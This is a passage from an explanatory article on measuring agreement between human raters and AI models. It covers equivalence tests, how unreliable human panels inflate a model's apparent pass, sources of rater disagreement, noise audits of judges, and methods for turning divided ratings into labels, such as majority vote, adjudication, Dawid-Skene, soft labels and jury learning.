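Baumartz and colleagues' own results are more encouraging. They used 15 openly available models to score 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine. Two to five trained raters had already scored each answer, mostly on yes-or-no criteria such as whether the student had named the most likely diagnosis. When they used the best combination of model and prompt for each criterion, replacing one human rater with a model maintained or improved agreement on 91 of 103 criteria, and a model passed the Alternative Annotator Test on 90.

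Baumartz and colleagues tried dozens of combinations on every task, so the best one's results are probably partly due to luck. A school that wanted to use one of these models should test its chosen combination on new answers. The researchers also say that checking against human ratings is still necessary.

### How a noisy panel makes passing easier

All of these methods except the 0.70 minimum for essays compare the model with people, so a model can do better simply because the people do worse. The individual equivalence index shows this most clearly. Suppose each radiologist's measurements have random errors with variance σ², and the model's have variance τ² plus a constant bias b. If the errors are independent and the radiologists have no bias of their own, two radiologists differ by 2σ² on average (in squared terms), while the model and a radiologist differ by b² + τ² + σ². The index is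 therefore

γ = b² + τ² − σ²

For a model with no bias and a typical error of 3 mm, the index is 9 − 4 = +5 when the radiologists' typical error is 2 mm. If the radiologists are careless and their typical error is 4 mm, the index for the same model falls to 9 − 16 = −7.

A margin that grows with human disagreement makes this worse. In Omar and colleagues' test, replacing one of three human labels with a random one leaves only one of the three pairs entirely human, so alpha falls to about a third of its previous value. If human alpha is 0.60, it falls by 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so random labels clearly fail. If human alpha is only 0.09, it falls by 0.06 and the margin is 0.091. Random labels can then pass because alpha started too low to fall by more than the margin. This matches the team's simulations, in which random labels began to pass once human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues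 recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

Something similar seems to have happened on the fact-checking task, where human alpha was 0.098. He and colleagues also ran their test with random labels in place of the model's. The random labels failed too, but their p-value of 0.092 was closer to passing than GPT-4o mini's 0.155. Because random labels did better than the model's, we can't learn much about the model from this test.

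Inconsistency among human raters has two opposite effects on the Alternative Annotator Test. It makes the raters easier for the model to beat, but it also makes the comparison with the remaining raters more erratic, so more cases are needed to show a win. In Calderon and colleagues' simulations, a model of fixed quality generally needed fewer cases to pass when the raters were less reliable. Passing became easier still when unreliable raters had many categories to choose from, because the model and the person left out often both failed to match anyone, which counts as a tie. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit this by deliberately recruiting weak raters. When agreement is low, they recommend an ε of no more than 0.10 and a larger number of cases.

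Researchers can guard against most of this with little extra work. They can publish the agreement between the human raters next to the model's result, and set a minimum for it before the study, as the essay-scoring criteria do for the program. They can also rerun the test with the model's answers replaced by random labels, and again with the most common answer given to every case. If either replacement passes, the model's pass isn't meaningful, because the human raters disagree too much or too many of the cases have the same answer.

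## Why human decision makers disagree

Low agreement on a panel can have different causes. The MYCIN specialists sometimes contradicted themselves when filling out a confusing form, and they disagreed about whether one patient needed a second drug. A clearer form might have prevented the contradictions, but it would not have settled the disagreement about the drug.

### Seven sources of disagreement

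Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had labelled data themselves. They distinguish raters' mistakes from unclear instructions, cases with too little information, and questions that depend on a rater's values. It also helps to separate cases that can be read in more than one way, stable differences in strictness between raters, and a person's inconsistency over time.

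A *slip* is an answer that the rater would correct on a second look, with the same information and instructions. For example, a rater who skims restaurant reviews for keywords may mark "not good at all" as positive.

*Missing information* means that the case lacks the facts a rater needs to choose between answers. One of the researchers interviewed had asked crowd workers to judge how clear websites' terms of service were. Stripping out the web formatting made the text easier to read but could also remove the bold type and font sizes that affect how clear a page is. Workers who saw only plain text would have had to guess about these.

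Instructions are *unclear* when the case contains the facts but the rules don't say which answer those facts call for. Another interviewee's team coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and couldn't tell whether to count an interrupted exchange once or three times. The team decided to code longer passages, expecting agreement to rise. But a remark a lawyer repeated five times now counted once, although repetition probably affects a jury. Fixing the instructions this way can make ratings more reliable but less valid.

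A case *allows more than one reading* when competent raters following the same clear instructions can defend different interpretations of it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which "that can talk" could grammatically describe either the bird or the cage.

Raters differ in *strictness* when one consistently applies higher thresholds than another on the same scale. Two examiners may rank a pile of essays in the same order while one gives every essay a lower mark.

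In a *difference of values*, raters agree about the facts and their meaning but disagree about what matters. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, described a bank robbery to American federal judges. The offender was 18 to 24 years old, had no record, had followed the lead of others and had pleaded guilty, but a victim had been seriously hurt. Of 101 judges, 39% said the main purpose of their sentence was deterring other people, 25% said rehabilitation, 18% said deterring this offender, 10% said retribution, and 8% said keeping the offender away from the public.

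*Inconsistency over time* means that one person judges the same case differently on different occasions. Slips cause some of it, but a doctor may also reach one conclusion on Monday and another on Friday, and be unable to say which was the mistake.

| Source | Would more training remove it? | Would more information about the case? | Would more raters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Partly | No | They outvote slips if the slips are independent |
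| Missing information | No | Yes, if the information exists | No, they add more guesses |
| Unclear instructions | Only if it settles the unclear point | No | No |
| More than one reading | It can impose a convention | Sometimes, if context rules out a reading | No, but they show how common each reading is |
| Strictness | Partly, if raters practise on the same examples | No | They make the average depend less on any one rater |
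| Values | Rarely, unless a rule settles the question | Rarely | No, but they measure the split more precisely |
| Inconsistency over time | Partly | No | They cancel much of it in the average |

Choosing the wrong remedy for disagreement can be unfair and wasteful. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that managers often treat all labels with low agreement as errors, reject them and refuse to pay the workers. If unclear instructions caused the disagreement, the next group of workers will disagree just as much.

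### Noise audits

In a *noise audit*, many professionals independently decide the same cases, and the auditor measures how far their decisions differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe the method in their 2021 book *Noise*, which uses "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. An organisation can run an audit without knowing the right answers, since two different prices for one insurance policy can't both be right.

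Two of the three ran an audit at an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between underwriters pricing the same policy was 55%, and the median difference between adjusters valuing the same claim was 43%. If the difference is a percentage of the average of the two prices, one underwriter might ask $7,250 and another $12,750. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10%.

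In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), 50 federal judges in the region around New York read reports on defendants and said what sentences they would give. They received five reports a week for six weeks, about as many cases as they would normally sentence in half a year. The researchers selected the first 20 from real reports to represent the courts' ordinary work, and changed names and other identifying facts.

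In one of these cases, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave at least 15 years and another twelve gave 8 years or less, so a few extreme judges alone did not cause this spread. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Parole would have narrowed the differences in practice. In the case with the widest range, the minimum time before parole ranged from one year to six years and eight months.

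The results also suggest that experience does little to make judges agree. The 32 judges who had served longest disagreed substantially among themselves. So did the judges in Brooklyn's federal district, all of whom had spent at least two years in a system where judges discussed sentences with colleagues. Partridge and Eldridge could not rule out that experience helps slightly, but these judges had about as much practice as any training programme could offer.

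Clancy and colleagues ran the first national survey of this kind in 1979. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges and showed each one 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. The main analysis covers 208 of the judges. The average prison term was seven years, and according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of three and a half years.

Missing information may explain some of the disagreement, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. Each invented case consisted of just seven facts, so Clancy and colleagues treat their figures only as indications. However, the judges in the 1974 study had read full reports on real defendants, and they disagreed widely too.

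### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three parts. *Level noise* is variation in how severe judges are on average. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Noise* explains that *stable pattern noise* comes from judges weighing the features of a case differently. A judge may be harsh on robbers and lenient with fraudsters. *Occasion noise* comes from mood, weather and anything else that depends on when the judge decides.

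Suppose two judges each sentence a robber and a fraudster, then sentence both again months later without remembering their first decisions. The table gives the sentences in years.

| | Robbery, first time | Robbery, second time | Fraud, first time | Fraud, second time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Judge B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

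Judge A's average sentence is one year above the overall average of 6 years, and judge B's is one year below it. The average squared difference, which measures level noise, is 1.

The average robbery sentence is 8 years and A is generally one year stricter than average, so we would expect A to give robbers 9 years. A's two robbery sentences average 11 years, which is 2 more. For fraud, we would expect 5 years from A, but A's sentences average 3, which is 2 less. B's average is 2 years less than expected for robbery and 2 years more for fraud. Pattern noise is the average of the four squared differences, each of which is 4, so it is also 4.

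Finally, every sentence is one year away from that judge's own average for the case, so occasion noise is 1. Adding the parts gives

1 (level) + 4 (pattern) + 1 (occasion) = 6

This is also the average squared distance between each sentence and the average for its case. The square root, about 2.4 years, is the overall noise in the original units. (A real analysis would adjust for the small numbers of judges and occasions.)

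We need the second round of sentences for this calculation because, with only one decision per judge and case, we can't separate occasion noise from pattern noise. From the first round alone, we would calculate pattern noise as 1, and from the second round alone as 9. The average is 5, which is the true pattern noise of 4 plus the occasion noise of 1.

Clancy and colleagues attributed 45% of the variance in prison terms to differences between the cases, 21% to differences in judges' average severity, and 34% to interactions, which are mostly differences in how judges responded to particular facts. The first 45% is not noise, because different crimes should get different sentences. Differences in average severity, or level noise, make up 38% of the remaining variance. The other 62% mixes pattern noise with occasion noise, which the data do not separate.

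Some of the pattern was still stable. Sixteen cases allow fifteen independent comparisons, so if the 34% were all random scatter, each comparison would account for about 2.3%. Just one of them, the difference in how judges treated robbery and fraud, accounted for 11.7%. Since each judge sentenced eight robbers and eight fraudsters, chance is unlikely to have made so many judges consistently harsher on one crime or the other. The 21% may also include some occasion noise, because each judge decided all the cases in one interview, and a judge who was irritable that morning would look like a strict judge.

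In the earlier study, Partridge and Eldridge also found that most of the disagreement was not about general severity. Very few judges were consistently severe or consistently lenient, and almost all were relatively harsh in some cases and mild in others. The U.S. Sentencing Commission notes in its summary of the study that some judges were lenient with drug traffickers and tough on white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse. *Noise*, in a passage quoted by Econlib, makes the general claim that noise is "mostly a product not of level differences but of interactions".

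Correcting for judges' strictness, for example by adding a year to every sentence a lenient judge gives, would remove level noise but leave the larger part of the disagreement.

### One right answer or several

The *error view* of disagreement assumes that each case has one right answer and treats any other answer as a mistake. This is correct for some tasks. A radiologist who gives careful reasons for calling a mammogram healthy is still wrong if the patient has cancer, and that reading should not be preserved as a valuable perspective.

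The view is also persuasive where nobody can establish the right answer, because an institution often has to treat like cases alike. A court must give each defendant one sentence, even when its judges favour different ones. Partridge and Eldridge used "disparity" to mean different judges treating similar defendants differently. Such disparity is unfair to the defendants even if nobody knows the right sentence. Similarly, an insurer loses customers when an underwriter's price is too high and loses money when it is too low, and these losses don't cancel out.

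The *label-variation view*, also known as perspectivism, treats much disagreement as information about the case or about the people judging it. Barbara Plank, a researcher in language technology, argued for the idea in 2022 under the name "human label variation". The view is strongest when a question has no answer apart from how people respond. Chew and colleagues imagine two raters judging the remark "You're being ridiculous", one of whom always finds it offensive while the other never does. Calling either rater mistaken would require a standard of offensiveness independent of what anyone finds offensive. A majority vote would produce a label, but it would misdescribe one of the two raters' reactions, no matter how many more raters were hired.

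Disagreement can be useful even when there is a right answer. If ten specialists split six to four on a patient's scan, that patient probably needs another test more urgently than one whose scan all ten agree on. Recording only the majority opinion hides this difference.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. In *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, an interview with The Conversation, Kahneman uses "noise" only for unwanted variation and accepts that diversity of opinion is often desirable. But the same disagreement can be both informative and harmful. The judges' different aims for the young bank robber reflect a legitimate debate about the purpose of punishment, yet for the defendant, getting a judge who favours deterrence rather than rehabilitation is still a matter of luck.

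The choice between the views depends partly on how the labels will be used. Data can't determine that, but it can show how much of the disagreement is stable and whether it comes from the cases, the raters or particular combinations of the two.

### Splitting the variance in labels

Chew and colleagues built a statistical framework to measure these parts. In their model, a label depends on the item's true answer, the item's difficulty, the rater's general tendencies, the rater's own interpretation of that item, and temporary influences such as fatigue. The last three correspond roughly to level, pattern and occasion noise. They favour assuming a single truth when item difficulty accounts for most of the variation, and keeping the different answers when most of it comes from stable differences between raters or pairs of raters.

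VariErr, the dataset used to test the framework, contains 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same raters reviewed everyone's labels and reasons without knowing whose they were, and marked whether each one made sense. On a typical item, a reviewer accepted a label about 90% of the time.

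| What the variation in reviewers' verdicts came from | Variance | Share of these four parts |
|---|---|---|
| How readily each reviewer accepted labels in general | 1.16 | 49% |
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Particular pairings of labeller and reviewer | 0.23 | 10% |
| The labeller | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits the label-variation view better, but the table only partly supports this. The largest part is the reviewers' general readiness to accept labels, which looks like strictness. The pairings, which are the best evidence that raters interpret sentences in their own ways, account for a tenth. In four of the sixteen pairings, a rater reviews their own labels. People probably endorse their own reasoning more readily than other people's, so some of that tenth may not reflect a shared outlook between raters.

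Chew and colleagues also found that labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, but that raters were less likely to reject their own labels on those items. They take the lower rejection rate as a sign that people stood by their own readings. However, they counted an item as ambiguous if the reviews had accepted more than one label for it, so a rater who rejected their own label made the item less likely to count as ambiguous. This could explain at least part of the lower rejection rate.

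The framework also allows for inconsistency over time, but VariErr can't be used to measure it properly because the raters labeled each sentence only once. The two "trials" in the analysis are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which also depends on whether the explanation made sense. Chew and colleagues present their results as evidence for label variation, not proof. They say that raters may agree because they use the same misleading shortcut or learned from the same examples.

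In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for stable individual habits in the same dataset. They trained a program to identify which of the four raters had produced a label and its explanation, after removing as much of the sentences' own content as they could. The program was right 57.3% of the time from one annotation and 96.4% of the time when it averaged 50 annotations by the same person, compared with 25% for guessing.

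The raters therefore had persistent habits, though these are hard to detect in a single answer. Some habits were stylistic and could help the program identify a rater even if the rater's opinions were not distinctive. For example, one rater tended to write longer explanations and another used more words such as "might". The labels are more direct evidence that the four raters used the categories differently, since one chose "neither" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. They may have differed in interpretation, in strictness or in how they understood the instructions.

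### Asking the same person twice

The direct way to measure inconsistency is to have people decide the same cases again. Researchers call the result *test–retest reliability*, but few measure it. Abercrombie and colleagues, cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported it.

Researchers can use repeated ratings to work out how much disagreement between raters remains after accounting for each rater's own inconsistency. Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions, and each gives their usual answer 90% of the time. Each will then match their own earlier answer in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If the two always had the same usual answer, they would also match each other in 82% of cases, and inconsistency would explain all their disagreement.

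Now suppose they match each other in only 70%. When their usual answers differ, they match only if exactly one of them departs from the usual answer, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If s is the share of cases on which they have the same usual answer, then

0.82s + 0.18(1 − s) = 0.70

This gives s = 0.81, so the raters' usual answers differ in about 19% of cases. The calculation assumes that their lapses are independent and equally common in every case, which is optimistic because people are less consistent on hard cases.

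Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, followed one expert over a longer period than most such studies. The expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the plot, such as "contact" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the expert's own rounds was moderate to good on where segments began, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.73. Agreement on the labels was only a little better than chance, with a kappa between 0.17 and 0.29, even though the expert had invented the categories.

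Many of the expert's changes between runs followed a pattern, so carelessness doesn't explain them well. In one myth, there were 30 cases where the expert started a plot function one step earlier or later than in another run, when chance would produce 12. The expert seems to have read the story in much the same way each time but been unsure where one phase ended and the next began. The categories had names but no definitions, so clearer instructions might have helped.

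Three LLMs repeated their labels more consistently than the human expert, with kappas between 0.50 and 0.85, but their runs were almost simultaneous. Shvets suggests that if the labels in a supposedly human annotation are as stable as its boundaries, the annotation may come from a model. That would help detect raters who secretly use chatbots, but one expert's results are far too little evidence to support it.

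Repeating a case shows whether a rater's answer is stable, but not why. Chew and colleagues imagine a rater who twice marks as false the statement that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, because they don't know the medical fact. Someone who misread the instructions will also repeat the same wrong answers, and will look just like a person with a principled minority view. Asking raters for their reasons can help tell these cases apart, as can giving them the missing fact and seeing whether they change their minds.

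When a rater judges the same case twice and gives different answers, it is hard to tell why. The rater may have made a mistake, the case may be finely balanced, or the rater may have learned something in the meantime. The interval between the two judgments also affects the result. After a day, raters may remember their first answers and repeat them, which makes them look more reliable than they are. After a year, their standards may have changed. Researchers have not agreed on how long to wait.

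### Differences between groups of raters

Stable differences between raters may be related to traits such as age, gender or nationality. This matters for safety ratings, which developers use to decide what a chatbot may say. Most datasets have too few ratings per item to separate a group's tendency from one person's. In 2023, Google researchers released the DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) to study these differences. Large, deliberately varied groups of people rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations, so researchers can compare demographic groups on identical material. A later dataset, DIVE, applies a similar design to AI-generated images.

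A difference between groups can explain little of the disagreement among individuals and still change a panel's decision. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size call a reply unsafe. Across both groups, the individual ratings have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the difference between the groups contributes 0.1² = 0.01, or 4% of the variance. The other 96% is disagreement among members of the same group. But a panel would probably vote the reply unsafe if all its members came from the first group, and safe if they all came from the second.

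In Brooklyn's district, 57% of sentences were more severe than the median for the same case across the whole region, compared with 34% in the four smaller districts. But Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the district mattered much less than the individual judge. In the national survey, southern judges gave heavier sentences than others, and judges who called themselves liberal gave lighter ones than conservatives. Region, politics and views about the purposes and success of punishment together explained about 40% of the variation in judges' average prison terms. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from 116 judges and a method that picks the best predictors from a longer list.

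Groups of raters can differ reliably without holding different values. One group may be less familiar with the slang in a conversation, or may have read a translated version of the instructions. With enough groups and conversations, some gaps will also appear by chance. To make a convincing case that values differ, researchers would need to find the same gap in new raters and new conversations, and check that it persists when everyone understands what was said.

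## Turning divided ratings into labels

Most ways of scoring a model need one reference label for each case, even when the raters disagree. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers, three of whom believed that some of their cases were genuinely ambiguous but still had to give each case a single label because the next stage of the project required it.

When raters disagree, the label can depend on how their ratings are combined. Suppose five raters, A to E, look at ten photographs of the back of the eye and say whether each patient needs to see a specialist.

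| Photograph | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5 and 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9 and 10 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Only photograph 1 seriously divides the panel. On each of the others, one rater disagrees with the other four.

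### Majority vote

A majority vote labels photograph 1 "no". Voting takes little effort and is common. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that used a simple majority, 27 that brought in extra raters, eight that held meetings to settle disagreements and nine that dropped disputed items. Dropping every disputed photograph would remove all ten here, and in a larger set it would leave only the easy ones.

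The argument for majority voting is that independent errors tend to cancel. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With five such raters, the majority is right in 94.2% of cases. But if the raters all make the same errors, the majority is right in only 80% of cases, however many raters there are.

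Voting can even lower accuracy when some cases are much harder than others. Suppose each rater is always right on two thirds of the cases but right only 40% of the time on the rest, so their average accuracy is still 80%. On the hard cases, a majority of three is right only 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 78.4%, slightly worse than a single rater's.

Majority voting assumes that each case has one right answer, that most raters tend to find it, and that all raters deserve equal weight. It also discards the size of the split, so photographs 1 and 4 get the same label, "no".

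### Adjudication

*Adjudication* means settling a disagreement through discussion or by asking another expert. If the five raters met to discuss photograph 1, A might point out a tiny bleed that the others had missed, and the label would change to "yes". Or C might show that the supposed bleed was dust on the camera lens, and the label would stay "no".

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on real photographs. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 images for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. The table compares that consensus with the majority vote of their independent grades.

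| Grade after discussion | Images | Majority vote was lower | Same | Majority vote was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | – | 1,469 | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 58 | 62 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 25 | 118 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 13 | 36 | 1 |
| Proliferative (most advanced) | 16 | 1 | 15 | – |

Discussion changed 113 grades, or 6.2%, and made 97 of them more severe. The overall percentage is low because most of the eyes were healthy. Of the 210 images that the specialists finally graded moderate or worse, the majority vote had missed 25, or 11.9%. Individually, the specialists had missed between 18% and 26%, so the majority vote missed fewer than any one specialist did.

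A separate panel of three ophthalmologists also graded the images, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases where their majority vote differed from the consensus. The most common reason, in 69 cases, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 39 cases, the disagreement was over whether a mark was a real lesion or an artifact of the photograph. Artifacts are a particular problem for voting because the same speck of dust can appear in many images and mislead several raters in the same way.

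Most of the changes were plausibly improvements, since a small lesion is easy to recognise once somebody points it out, but the study had no later outcome to check them against. The same three specialists cast the votes and reached the consensus, so the 11.9% measures how often the group changed its grade. They also agreed on more precise boundaries between the grades along the way, so some changes reflect a new rule rather than a corrected mistake.

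Discussion can also let a senior or stubborn member prevail, and nobody could tell this from the final label. It is also expensive, and Krause and colleagues adjudicated only 0.22% of the images they used to develop their grading program.

A cheaper method is to give the disputed cases to one more expert, whose leanings then strongly affect the labels. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked whether passages from French court decisions applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two legal experts disagreed on 339 of 1,015 pairs of passage and article. A third expert decided those and labeled 314 of them "no". As a result, 56% of the "no" labels in the final dataset belong to pairs that one of the first two experts had labeled "yes".

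The first expert said "yes" to half of the pairs and the second to two thirds. When they disagreed, the third expert sided with the stricter first expert 73.5% of the time. A more lenient third expert could have produced a very different dataset. The models' false positives were also concentrated on the disputed pairs, where it is least clear that the models were wrong.

*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* tested a method that puts less pressure on raters to conform. In the 2024 study, law students were told where they had disagreed, but not what the others had answered, and could then revise their own work. Agreement on which text stated an exception to a rule rose from an alpha of 0.61 to 0.79, but agreement on if-then statements fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.74. Raters can catch their own mistakes this way, but differences of interpretation may well remain.

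Adjudication assumes that there is one right answer and that discussion or expertise will find it. It also removes the evidence of disagreement, unless the researchers publish the original ratings. Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, surveyed datasets used for machine learning in law and found that their creators had removed all traces of disagreement from every dataset. The creators often published little about how they had arrived at the final labels, which made it hard to judge how reliable the process was. Braun finds this strange in law, where much of the courts' work is settling disputes over what a text means.

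### Weighting raters by their accuracy

A vote could give more weight to better raters, but to know who is better, researchers seem to need the right answers, which is what they are trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way around this. The *Dawid–Skene model* starts from provisional labels, such as the majority votes, and alternates between two steps:

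1. Treat the current labels as correct and estimate how often each rater errs.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for each case.

The calculation repeats these steps until the figures stop changing. From the second round on, step 1 uses the probabilities from step 2, so a doubtful label gets less weight.

A simplified version uses one accuracy figure per rater. On the ten photographs, A and B each match the majority nine times, so their estimated accuracy is 90%. C, D and E each match it seven times, so theirs is 70%. Half the majority labels are "yes", so both answers start out equally likely.

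If the right answer for photograph 1 is "yes", then A and B were right and the other three were wrong, and the probability of these ratings is 0.9² × 0.3³ = 0.0219. If the right answer is "no", the probability of the same ratings is 0.1² × 0.7³ = 0.0034. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.0219 / (0.0219 + 0.0034), or about 86%, even though three of the five raters answered "no", because A and B are more accurate.

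| Round | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C, D and E | Probability that photograph 1 is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| 2 | 98% | 61% | 99.9% |
| Final result | 100% | 60% | 100% |

Ten photographs are too few to be certain that A and B never make mistakes. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, warn that the standard calculation often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. They recommend a Bayesian version, which starts from a weak assumption that raters are usually right and accounts for the full range of plausible error rates.

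The full model gives each rater a separate set of error rates for each possible right answer. The probability that a case's right answer is k is

P(k) = πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × … ÷ (the sum of the same product over all possible answers)

Here πₖ is the share of all cases whose right answer is k, and θ₁ₖ is the probability that rater 1 would give the rating they gave if k were right. The separate rates matter because raters can be good at recognising one answer and bad at another. Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to five dentists' readings of dental X-rays. They estimated that four of the dentists were highly accurate on healthy teeth and less accurate on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at recognising decayed teeth than healthy ones.

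They also reanalysed data from the 1979 paper, in which five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale. For 40 patients, the model left almost no doubt about the right category. For one of the other five, it gave a 60% chance of category 2 and a 40% chance of category 1. A majority vote would not have flagged that patient as uncertain.

The model needs at least three independent raters. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* explains that with only two, researchers can measure agreement but can't estimate either rater's error rates. Adding raters doesn't help if their errors are linked, because the model assumes that, among cases with the same right answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If raters A and B shared a mistaken rule, the calculation would wrongly count their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence.

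It also assumes that each item has a right answer. Suppose the ten items were online comments and the raters were judging whether each one is offensive. The same ratings would still give C, D and E an estimated accuracy of only 60%, although they may just take offence at different things. The final labels would hide this disagreement, as a majority vote does, but the error rates would show which raters the model had discounted.

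### Labels made without the evidence

None of these methods can supply information the raters never had. For *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) spent 11 months observing managers at one health care organisation run pilot studies of five AI tools. All five tools came with promises of impressive performance, but several did extremely poorly.

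One tool the managers considered classified mammograms as likely cancer or likely benign. In its developers' tests, it had outperformed every expert. The managers found that the reference labels came from a panel of radiologists who had judged each case from a single mammogram, the same image the tool received. They knew that no radiologist should settle a diagnosis that way. The best evidence is a biopsy and the patient's later health. Without a biopsy, a radiologist would compare the mammogram with earlier images, order an ultrasound or other scans, and consider the physical examination and family history.

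The developers had defended their test as a fair comparison because the radiologists and the tool had the same information. Comparators should have the same information as the tool, but a reference label should use the best evidence available, including evidence that neither of them has. Otherwise, a tool can score well by reproducing what radiologists would guess from one image, whether or not the patient has cancer. The managers decided to work with the organisation's own data scientists on a new tool with better labels.

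This qualitative study covers one organisation, and the article gives no figures for the pilots, so it can't show how common the problem is. Still, before trusting a reported accuracy, a buyer should ask who made the labels, what they could see, and how experts in that field normally check such decisions.

### Soft labels and individual answers

Researchers can also leave the disagreement in the data. A *soft label* records the share of raters who chose each answer, so photograph 1 becomes 40% "yes" and 60% "no". Developers can train a model on these shares by giving it a penalty of

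−(0.4 log p + 0.6 log(1 − p))

where p is the model's predicted probability of "yes". The penalty is smallest when p is 0.4, so the model learns to predict how people will split. Harvey and colleagues cite work suggesting that models trained on such disagreement may outperform models trained on cleaner labels.

This 40% is a share of people, so it is meaningful even if there is no right answer, whereas the 86% in the first round of the Dawid–Skene calculation is the estimated chance that "yes" is the one right answer.

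Soft labels rely on the raters being a fair sample of the people whose opinions matter, and five raters are a very small sample. If two of five say "yes", the share among all similar raters could plausibly be from about 12% to 77%. Estimating it to within ten points would take about 90 raters. A soft label also gives a careless answer the same weight as a considered one, and it doesn't record who gave which answer. If every comment in a dataset has a soft label of 40%, the labels don't show whether the same two raters objected to everything or different people objected to different comments.

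Keeping every rater's answer preserves that distinction. Researchers can calculate any of the other labels from these answers later, but they can't recover individual answers from a majority vote. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) does this for a collection of court decisions. An arbiter settled every disagreement about the type of argument by choosing one of the labels the original raters had proposed, and the researchers published all the raters' labels alongside the final ones. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) also needed individual answers to find that four raters had persistent labelling habits.

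With individual records, somebody still has to decide what to do with the divided cases. The records are also of little use if each rater has labelled only a few items, and they can threaten raters' privacy when they include personal details such as political views or sexual orientation.

The raters' instructions are a good guide to which kind of label to use. *Web(er) of Hate* draws on a distinction between *prescriptive* instructions, under which raters apply one fixed rule, and *descriptive* ones, under which they give their own views. A single label suits prescriptive instructions, but it discards the range of views that descriptive instructions are meant to collect.

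### Choosing the jury

When people disagree about values, the label depends on whose ratings count. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) includes a preliminary analysis of tweets on which raters agreed little overall, with a kappa of 0.25. Many demographic groups agreed well among themselves, but their ratings differed significantly from the majority's. A majority vote on those tweets would have consistently overruled these groups rather than cancelling out random errors.

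In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the user of a model choose whose ratings determine the label. They trained a program on a large dataset of comments to predict how each rater would score a new comment, from not toxic to very toxic. The user fills 12 seats on a jury by specifying, for example, how many should go to women, to Black raters or to conservatives. The program draws matching raters at random, predicts their scores and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and uses the median of the 100 averages.

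If photograph 1 were a comment insulting a group that A and B belong to, a jury with three fifths of its seats reserved for people like them would label it toxic, but a jury with two fifths would not.

The program predicted individual raters' scores with an average error of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes the same prediction for every rater. A version given only each rater's demographic groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individual raters. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a few jurors represent a whole group.

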